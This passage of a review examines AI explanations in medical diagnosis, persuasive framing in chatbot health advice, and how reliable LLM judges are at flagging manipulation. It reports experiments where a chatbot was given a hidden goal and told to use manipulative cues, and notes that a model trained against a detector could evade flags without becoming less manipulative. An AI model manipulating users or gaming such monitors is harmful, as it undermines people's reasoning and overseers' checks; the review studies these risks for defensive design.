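Compared with the confidence score alone, the written explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same size for a less accurate AI, the explanation would subtract more points than it added overall once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

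The explanations tended to apply a real medical criterion to an ambiguous feature, and rarely described features that weren't in the picture. When the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other. Asymmetry is a warning sign for melanoma, so a lay person had little reason to doubt the explanation.

The 153 physicians had a much harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs. The AI was right in about 79% of cases. Without help, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time, and the AI's help raised this by about 21 points. The written explanation helped least, with a gain of 17.7 points against 25.8 for the confidence score alone, but this difference could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed, whichever explanation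 they saw.

Xu and colleagues may be right that physicians are resilient to bad advice, but their experiment is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The physicians' accuracy started at 11.5%, so it couldn't fall by more than 11.5 points, whereas the lay participants' accuracy could fall by nearly 70. A physician who replaced their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also have followed bad advice without changing the accuracy figure.

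The researchers made a fairer comparison by giving 320 medical students the same task as the physicians. They classed participants as deferential if they were never right when the AI was wrong, and the share who were deferential was about 7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students. But at 11.5% accuracy, a physician who ignored the AI would still have roughly a three in four chance of missing every one of the two or three cases where the AI was wrong. The measure therefore partly reflects knowledge of dermatology, which may be why the physicians did better.

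More encouragingly, physicians who were more confident also tended to be more accurate when they had written explanations (a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI). But lay people's confidence became a worse guide to their accuracy when the AI was wrong and came with a written explanation. Explanations may also make specialists more accurate. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% when explanations were added, although 20 of them did worse with the explanations.

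### Seeing the AI's answer first

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's suggestion over one's own judgement. Anchoring is a related effect in which the first answer a person sees pulls their later judgement towards it. Either could skew the judgement of a clinician who sees the AI's diagnosis before examining the picture.

In the dermatology experiment, more physicians counted as deferential when the AI's diagnosis came first, and the increase was largest, at 19 points, in the group with written explanations. Adjusting for differences between participants reduced that increase to about 12 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 29), so it could be due to chance. The adjusted increases for heat maps and similar images were 9 to 10 points, so written explanations didn't clearly increase deference more than images did. Final accuracy was about the same whether or not the AI's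 diagnosis came first.

Accounts of the study differ in how strongly they state the result, and the more cautious wording fits the data better. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu, the lead author, as saying that explanations shown first "produced particularly strong deference" among physicians. The abstract of the published paper, in Stanford's *All Publications*, says only that showing the diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

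If the effect is real, it has a plausible cause. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu explains that a clinician normally has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI's against it. A physician who reads the AI's explanation first has nothing yet to check it against. The explanation also suggests how to interpret the picture. After reading "irregular border", a physician may see an irregular border where they would otherwise have seen a blurry one. A heat map shows where to look but leaves the interpretation to the physician, and a bare diagnosis includes no argument. The experiment didn't test whether this happened.

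### Order and emphasis in consent

Before an operation, a patient has to give informed consent, which means understanding the options and risks well enough to agree or refuse. A chatbot could help by answering questions for as long as the patient likes. Mourão and Juliasse worry that its answers would also determine which facts come first and which get the most space, and so which seem relevant. A clinician would normally be answerable for those choices. The framing could have more influence when an answer sounds confident, is well organized and seems complete, because patients can't easily tell whether they trust it for its accuracy or its tone.

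Suppose a consent summary opens with an operation's success rate and doesn't mention possible nerve damage until the sixth paragraph. It leaves nothing out, so a check for omissions would find no problem, and there may be no single phrase worth flagging. A tool could report the order, for example by noting that the first risk appears after 400 words, and offer a version with the benefits and risks side by side.

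Mourão and Juliasse propose that hospitals tell patients when AI shapes how consent information is organised, and name someone who is responsible if the framing contributes to a poor decision. They don't test this proposal in an experiment, and the notice resembles the general AI label that had no effect on persuasion in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. With a more specific notice, such as "This summary gives success rates for surgery but not for the alternatives", the patient would at least know what to ask about.

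### Emotion in replies to patients

In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash 100 questions in May 2025 that physicians had already answered on a telehealth website. Two coders labelled each sentence as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions. Neutral content was the most common kind in all 100 physician replies and in 99 of each chatbot's. The replies differed in length and in which emotion was most common after neutral content.

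| | Physicians | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 194 | 477 | 889 |
| US school grade needed to read the reply | 9.2 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Replies with compassion in second place | 57 | 80 | 51 |
| Replies with fear in second place | 10 | 11 | 33 |
| Replies with hope in second place | 17 | 5 | 10 |

Both models are old, so the difference between them matters more than the exact figures. GPT-4o's responses expressed fear about as often as physicians' responses did, while Gemini's did so about three times as often. A patient's impression of how serious a symptom is could therefore depend on which chatbot they ask.

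Fear isn't necessarily a fault, though. The coders' definition covered any mention of danger, including "COVID-19 can be lethal", without judging whether the danger was real. Each of the two chatbots gave one reply that wasn't mainly neutral. The main emotion in those replies was fear according to the paper's text, but anger according to its abstract. Both replies told the person to seek immediate medical attention. If that advice was right, a tool that marked it as a fear appeal could have led someone to put off urgent care.

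### The same technique as a tool or a concern

Some health messages use persuasive techniques on purpose. In *Prompt engineering a large language model with evidence-based persuasive features*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tried to raise public confidence in mental health professionals with messages about depression. They first asked 168 people to rate pairs of texts. Attributing a text to a source such as the World Health Organization, with the rest of the wording unchanged, raised its credibility rating from 3.77 to 4.18 out of 5. Giving reasons and using familiar words with rhythm and rhyme also helped. Warm, empathetic language made the text more persuasive but not detectably more credible, so the researchers left it out.

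They then instructed DeepSeek-V3.2 to write passages with the three remaining features, and compared these with passages from a one-line prompt. Each set had 20 readers, who rated on a four-point scale how confident they were that an expert could help them if they were depressed. Confidence rose by 0.45 points in the first group and fell by 0.20 in the second. The first group started lower, but still finished about half a point ahead after adjustment for this. The pilot was small, and readers answered only one question, straight after reading, with no follow-up. The longer prompt also told the model to correct common misconceptions, so the features may not account for the whole difference.

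Li and colleagues point out that effective therapies for depression exist, but fewer than half of the people who need them seek professional care, so more confidence in professionals could do a lot of good. But a clinic selling an unproven treatment could use the same prompt, with the same appeal to authority and closing rhyme, and a detector that reads only the text would flag both messages alike. The encouragement that Poungpeth and colleagues found so often in chatbots' mental health conversations is similarly ambiguous.

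The two messages differ in whether the evidence supports the claim and in who benefits if the reader believes it. A clinician needs that information more than the name of the technique.

### What a clinical display should show

Neither the dermatology experiment nor the experiments on DISARM and intent disclosure tested flags for persuasive techniques with clinicians. Good trials of language models are scarce across medicine. Mourão and Juliasse cite a review of 4,609 clinical studies. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and only 19 of those 1,048 were prospective randomised trials. The design below therefore relies mostly on inference. In the table, "tested" means that researchers tried the feature with clinicians making a medical judgement.

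| What to show | For the statin answer | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technique and the exact passage | "Waiting is a gamble": fear appeal | Inferred | DISARM reduced belief shift among the public, but combined flags with other warnings |
| Absolute risks | Six in 100 without the drug, four in 100 with it, over ten years | Inferred | Carling and colleagues' trial, in which lay people made a hypothetical choice |
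| Omitted harms and alternatives | Muscle pain; changes to diet; waiting and testing again | Proposed | Clinicians have checked lists of omissions for OmitEHR, but without using them to make a decision |
| The source and strength of the evidence | No source given for "Most cardiologists agree" | Proposed | Li and colleagues' finding that a source's name alone adds credibility |
| Uncertainty | How reliable the flag is, and how well the risk figures fit this patient | Inferred | Earlier research in which information about uncertainty improved decisions |
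| The display only after the clinician has recorded a view | A box for the clinician's own recommendation | Tested, inconclusive | The dermatology experiment, which used diagnoses instead of flags |

The absolute risks should probably come first, because they are the most relevant to the decision. If the tool can't work out the patient's starting risk, it should display "starting risk not given", because a plausible number that doesn't apply to the patient would be worse than no number.

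When a response cites a source, the display should show whether the source exists, whether it supports the sentence that cites it, and what kind of evidence it is, such as a large trial or one expert's opinion. A link alone isn't enough, because a chatbot can cite a respected organisation for something the organisation never recommended.

Tools should label uncertainty about whether a passage uses a persuasive technique separately from uncertainty about its medical claim. A tool might classify "Waiting is a gamble" as a fear appeal with high confidence but have no information about how dangerous waiting would be for this patient. If the tool showed only "90% confident" beside the passage, the clinician might apply that number to the medical claim.

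The display has to be short. At 240 words a minute, a clinician would need nearly four minutes to read one average Gemini reply in Burns's comparison, and a patient may bring a conversation with ten replies. The display could open with the chatbot's recommendation, the patient's question and the two or three points most likely to change the decision, and link to the full text. The question matters because a chatbot's answer depends on what the patient asked and left out. Mourão and Juliasse cite a study in which language models identified medical conditions with 94.9% accuracy on their own, but members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of responses.

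Patients need a simpler version. Written explanations misled lay people most in the dermatology experiment, so a patient's display should avoid long rationales and focus on facts the patient can check or take to a doctor. For the statin answer, it might read: "This answer doesn't give your risk of a heart attack. Ask your doctor what it is, and how much the drug would lower it." In the interview with Columbia DBMI, Xu similarly proposes that health AI should help patients arrive with their observations, what they've learned, what is still uncertain and the questions they want to ask.

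### When it should appear

When a patient brings in a chatbot's answer, the safest order for the clinician is probably to form a view first, then read the answer, then open the tool's flags. The evidence that order matters is weak, but writing down a provisional recommendation takes seconds. Many patients will begin by saying what the chatbot told them, so the clinician will already know its conclusion, but they can still work out the patient's risk before reading the chatbot's argument.

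Zewe describes an approach in which users give their own diagnosis before the AI suggests other conditions to consider. A flagging tool could work the same way, showing clinicians only the omissions and missing figures that their own assessment hadn't covered. This would also give them less to read.

If a hospital uses AI to draft consent forms or replies to patients, the clinician should see the tool's flags before anything is sent, so they can move a risk to the first paragraph or add a missing figure. A patient reading alone needs the flags beside the answer, before they decide what to do. The tool should not mark urgent advice, such as telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance, even if the wording is frightening. It should save any comments for a clinician to read later.

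Hospitals would also need to check whether clinicians keep using the display properly. Mourão and Juliasse suggest monitoring how long reviews take, how often clinicians overrule the AI, and whether they drift towards agreeing with it nearly every time. Hospitals could track how clinicians respond to flags in the same way. If clinicians accept almost all flags within a couple of seconds, they have probably stopped reading the flagged passages.

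## How often the flags are right

Researchers usually measure how often a tool's flags are right by comparing them with labels that people have given to a sample of responses. Those people often disagree with one another.

### Agreement between labellers

Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each labeller used each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

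Jaipersaud and colleagues report a kappa of 0.33 between GPT-4 and one human annotator for labelling a persuader's strategy as an appeal to logic, emotion or credibility. If the three appeals were equally common, GPT-4 and the annotator would have chosen the same label about 55% of the time. With only one human annotator, the comparison doesn't show how well two people would have agreed. On the simpler question of whether the listener had been persuaded, GPT-4's labels had a kappa of 0.80 with a manual check of 50 conversations.

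In the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, two experts labelled 53 chatbot responses. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.597 when averaged over the techniques and 0.847 when all the labels were pooled. An invented example with 50 responses and two techniques, in which the disagreements are split evenly between the two experts, shows how the same labels can produce such different numbers.

| | Both said yes | Both said no | Disagreed | Kappa |
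|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 30 | 16 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Time pressure | 1 | 45 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Average of the two kappas | | | | 0.56 |
| All 100 decisions pooled | 31 | 61 | 8 | 0.82 |

The experts disagreed about four responses for each technique. Both nearly always answered no for time pressure, so they would have agreed on 89% of the responses by chance, and the four disagreements lowered their agreement score much more than they did for logical appeals. The average gives the two techniques equal weight. Logical appeals dominate the pooled figure, which is also higher because both experts knew that logical appeals are common and time pressure is rare.

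The audit's kappa of 0.597 is the more relevant number for a tool that ignores logical appeals and flags rarer, more serious techniques. It may overstate how well the experts agreed independently, because the paper's description suggests that they discussed their disagreements before the researchers calculated kappa. The same process gave kappas of 0.906 and 0.912 on 65 Reddit comments, perhaps because comments tend to be shorter and contain fewer techniques.

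Low agreement between experts makes any accuracy score harder to interpret. Suppose a developer treats one expert's time pressure labels in the example as the truth and scores the other expert as if she were a detector. Each expert flagged three responses, but they had only one in common, so her precision and recall are both 33%. A detector with the same scores would look terrible, although it would be doing as well as an expert. A developer should therefore publish the human score beside the detector's for each technique, and consider dropping or merging techniques that experts can't agree on.

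### How LLM judges compare with people

Poungpeth and colleagues used the experts' labels to test Gemini 2.5 Flash, the LLM judge in their audit. They report an "accuracy@3" of 98.1% and a "precision@3" of 58.3%, where 3 is the maximum number of labels the judge could give one response. Since 98.1% is 52 out of 53, accuracy@3 is probably the share of responses in which at least one label was right. A judge could meet that standard for most responses just by naming logical appeal every time.

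The precision is more informative. Roughly four in ten of the judge's labels were wrong, even though the researchers counted a label as right if either expert had given it. They don't report recall, so it's unclear how many techniques the judge missed. With earlier prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer techniques than the experts and GPT-5 mini found more, so the researchers settled on asking for up to three. On the Reddit comments, the best setup had a similar precision (60.8%) but an accuracy@3 of only 73.3%.

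*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested a judge that looks for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, "othering" (turning the reader against an out-group) and sowing doubt about sources such as the news media. The judge was tested separately on clear and difficult cases.

| Responses | Who supplied the labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
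|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear examples with and without each cue | Two to five outside experts | 94.8% | 92.8% | 93.8% |
| Difficult cases, up to 100 for each cue | Two people following written definitions | 57.3% | 69.9% | Not reported |

An earlier version of the judge flagged all the difficult cases. People who use a flagging tool mostly look at what it flags, so 69.9% arguably reflects their experience better than 92.8%.

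However, the labels for the difficult cases are doubtful. The researchers had experts relabel a small number of them and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' agreement was 0.15 with the judge and −0.046, slightly worse than chance, with the lay labellers. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the judge recognises the cues more consistently than lay people do. That's possible, but 0.15 is also close to chance, and with so few examples the difference between the two figures may be noise. The experts, the lay people and the judge may have had different ideas of what counts as a borderline fear appeal.

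### Why rare techniques produce false flags

Even a fairly accurate detector will be wrong most of the time if it looks for something rare. Suppose 2% of responses contain a serious manipulative technique, and a detector catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 responses, 200 contain the technique and the detector flags 160 of those. It also flags 490 of the other 9,800. Only 160 of its 650 flags are correct, or about one in four. The general formula for the share of correct flags is:

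positive predictive value = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate)

The developer can change this share by moving the threshold at which the detector raises a flag. These invented settings all apply to the same 10,000 responses:

| Threshold | Recall | False alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags correct | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
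| Lenient | 95% | 15% | 190 | 1,470 | 11% | 10 |
| Middle | 80% | 5% | 160 | 490 | 25% | 40 |
| Strict | 60% | 1% | 120 | 98 | 55% | 80 |
| Very strict | 40% | 0.2% | 80 | 20 | 80% | 120 |

A researcher with staff to check every flag might choose the lenient setting. A tool for the public probably needs one of the strict settings, because readers will stop looking at the flags if they find that most are wrong. But a very strict tool misses 120 of the 200 cases.

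The same detector's flags can be right much more often in settings where manipulative tactics are more common. If 37% of responses contained one, as in the companion apps' replies to goodbyes, about 90% of the flags would be correct even at the middle threshold.

Precision depends on how common the cues are, so precision on a test set can be badly misleading. If the three scores for Akbulut and colleagues' clear examples all come from the same decisions, about 39% of those decisions involved a real cue, and the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6% of the others. If only 2% of responses contained a cue, about 30% of the flags from a judge with those error rates would be right, down from 93% on the test set.

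The judge's false alarm rate on ordinary text is evidently lower than that. It flagged 1.9% of responses in simulated conversations where the researchers told the chatbot only to help the user reach a decision. The researchers don't report how many of those flags were correct, so all of them could have been false alarms.

### New topics, languages and models

A detector that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Akbulut and colleagues ran experiments on public policy, finance and health, but used their judge only on public policy because they had validated it only there. A developer who wanted to use the judge on medical answers would have to validate it on those first.

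When the researchers gave the chatbot a hidden goal, the judge flagged 22.3% of its responses to simulated users and 8.8% of its responses to real people. Anyone who tests a detector on simulated conversations may therefore overestimate how common the cues are in real ones, and so how often a flag will be right. If those were the true rates, the middle-threshold detector above would have a precision of 82% with simulated users and 61% with real people.

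The general-purpose models that Piskorski and colleagues tested did worse in Russian, where the highest F1 was 0.28, than in Bulgarian or Polish, where the lowest was 0.32. But the Russian texts were Telegram posts and the others were parliamentary debates, so the kind of text may matter as much as the language.

In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge marked and categorised passages in AI-generated stories in African languages. The paper is not about persuasion, but the task is similar to that of a tool that highlights phrases. The judge's F1 for matching the exact passages that people had marked was 0.08 in Hausa and 0.07 in isiXhosa, rising only to 0.20 and 0.17 with credit for partial overlap.

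Detectors could also be less accurate on new chatbots, which may persuade in ways that the test responses didn't contain. The five models in the everyday audit behaved quite differently, and 53 labelled responses are too few to check whether the judge was equally accurate on all of them. A detector can also lose its validity if developers train a model against it, because the model may learn to avoid flags without becoming less manipulative.

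A judge might also label text from its own model family more leniently. Of the five models in the audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was also the judge, had the mix of techniques least like that of human commenters. The difference could come from how it writes or from how it labels its own writing, and the audit doesn't separate the two.

The researchers could check whether a judge misses techniques in its own family's text by having people and a judge from another company label the same responses. Suppose people found a technique in 15% of both Gemini's and Claude's responses, but a Gemini judge found it in 10% of Gemini's and 15% of Claude's. The judge would be missing a third or more of the cases in Gemini's responses. There seem to be no published figures of this kind for persuasive techniques.

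### Asking the same judge again

LLM judges can give different verdicts on the same question, even with the randomness setting at zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times each. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 40 of the pairs. For the other ten pairs, any two runs disagreed about a third of the time, so the average disagreement rate across all 50 pairs was 6.4%.

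The overall winner was the same in every run, so verdicts that change between runs may not matter much to someone counting techniques across thousands of responses. They matter more when a patient and a doctor open the same answer and see different flags.

A tool can reduce the problem by running the judge several times and taking a majority vote, but this takes a lot of computation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. Saving the first result and showing it to everyone takes less. The patient and the doctor would then see the same flag, though whether a borderline flag appeared at all would still depend on chance.

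Neither fix makes a judge more accurate. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), Llama 3 8B repeated its own scores exactly 97.3% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 92.3% of the time, yet Llama's scores matched human ratings less well than Qwen's. *Toward Cultural Alignment* reports a starker case, in which a judge's separate runs in Hausa matched one another with an F1 of 0.82, about ten times its score when compared with people.

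Small changes to the input are a harder test than plain repetition. According to *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash was almost perfectly consistent when it repeated one set of comparisons, with an alpha of 0.988. But swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict in 12.2% of cases in that set and 21.9% in a second set. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 3.5% and 2.0%, so newer judges may be much less sensitive to order.

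A flagging tool usually labels one response at a time, so its developer can't swap the order of two responses to test it. The developer could instead shuffle the list of techniques in the prompt, or paraphrase or translate the response, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does with safety judges. That study also found that different judges often give contradictory judgments of the same text, so replacing the model behind a tool could change its flags.

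### Does a flagged technique influence anyone?

Poungpeth and colleagues caution that a flag can be correct about the wording and still be a poor guide to its effect. Testing this requires measuring both the techniques in a conversation and the change in the person. Akbulut and colleagues' study is the most thorough attempt so far.

Researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion, learned more about the subject, gave their opinion again, and then had the chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition. One group read one-sided information cards. The other two talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers told the model to use manipulative cues with one of these groups and not to deceive the other.

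The table gives the results for public policy. The researchers counted a belief as stronger if the person moved at least halfway from their first answer to the end of the scale.

| | Chatbot told to use cues | Chatbot given only a goal | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not measured |
| Belief became stronger | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
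| Agreed to sign a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The chatbot used cues more than three times as often when told to, but the two chatbot groups had almost the same results, with no statistically significant differences. A tool that counted cues would have rated one chatbot as far more manipulative than the other, but that rating would have been of very little use for judging which one changed more minds.

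Instructions to manipulate sometimes increased the chatbot's influence in the other two subjects. In the health experiments, where people chose between two fictitious supplements, 55% of those who initially preferred the other product switched when the chatbot had instructions to use cues. When it had just a goal, 41% switched, compared with 46% after reading the cards. The researchers didn't measure cues in these conversations, so the extra influence may have come from something else in the instructions. They also warn that the chatbot seemed less engaging in the health experiments, possibly because of its built-in safeguards.

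Akbulut and colleagues then looked at individual cues in the policy conversations. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position when it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it had used othering or raised doubts about other sources. The chatbot may have used fear and guilt in response to people who were already resisting, so this doesn't show that fear appeals backfire. The researchers also made many comparisons without correcting for the number, and the judge's labelling errors could have hidden or distorted some of the links.

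These results also probably don't apply fully across countries, since outcomes in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The eight cues leave out making many factual claims, which may be a chatbot's most effective method of persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion was closely related to the number of factual claims in a conversation.

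Asking users whether they felt persuaded isn't a reliable substitute. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots changed people's moral ratings, but the 53 participants didn't find the influencing chatbot significantly more convincing or likeable than a neutral one. The study could have missed a small difference with so few people, though the statin trial points to the same conclusion.

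A flag may be worth showing even if the technique has no effect. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs a person by undermining their reasoning, whether or not it works. But the flag should describe the wording, not its effect on the reader.

### Tests before release

There is no agreed standard for these tools. The following tests are a proposal based on the failures described above.

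| What to test | Before public use | Also needed before clinical use |
|---|---|---|
| Reference labels | Two trained people label real responses independently, with a separate kappa for each technique | Clinicians label answers to questions from the clinic's own patients |
| Correct flags | People check a random sample of flags from ordinary use | Separate results for each language and type of medical question |
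| Missed techniques | People read unflagged responses and add known examples | Clinicians review every miss that could have changed treatment |
| Stability | Repeated runs, paraphrases, shuffled lists of techniques and several chatbots | A fixed version of the judge, with a full retest after any change |
| Effect on readers | A trial with both sound and harmful advice | A randomised trial with clinicians that includes deliberately wrong flags |

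The developer should decide what counts as a pass before seeing the results. For a public tool, requiring at least three quarters of the flags to be correct seems reasonable. Checking 200 flags would estimate the share of correct flags to within about six percentage points.

Measuring what the tool misses takes far more work. At the middle threshold in the invented example, only 40 of the 9,350 unflagged responses are missed cases, so a team would have to read over 2,300 unflagged responses to find about ten. Adding known examples to the test set helps, as long as the developer doesn't use that enriched set to estimate precision.

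The trial with readers should include the two checks missing from the DISARM experiment: a chatbot that gives sound advice and a group that sees flags on randomly chosen phrases.

Before clinical use, the tool also needs a separate test of whether it wrongly flags urgent advice. The team could run it on several hundred replies that correctly tell patients to seek emergency care. Even if it flagged none of 300, the true rate of wrong flags could be as high as 1%, so a busy service would need a larger test.

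The hospital could then run the tool for a few weeks with the flags hidden from staff, to see how many it raises and how many are right. Clinicians should use it only after that, in a randomised trial that measures whether their decisions improve, how long each case takes and how often they reject flags the researchers know are wrong.
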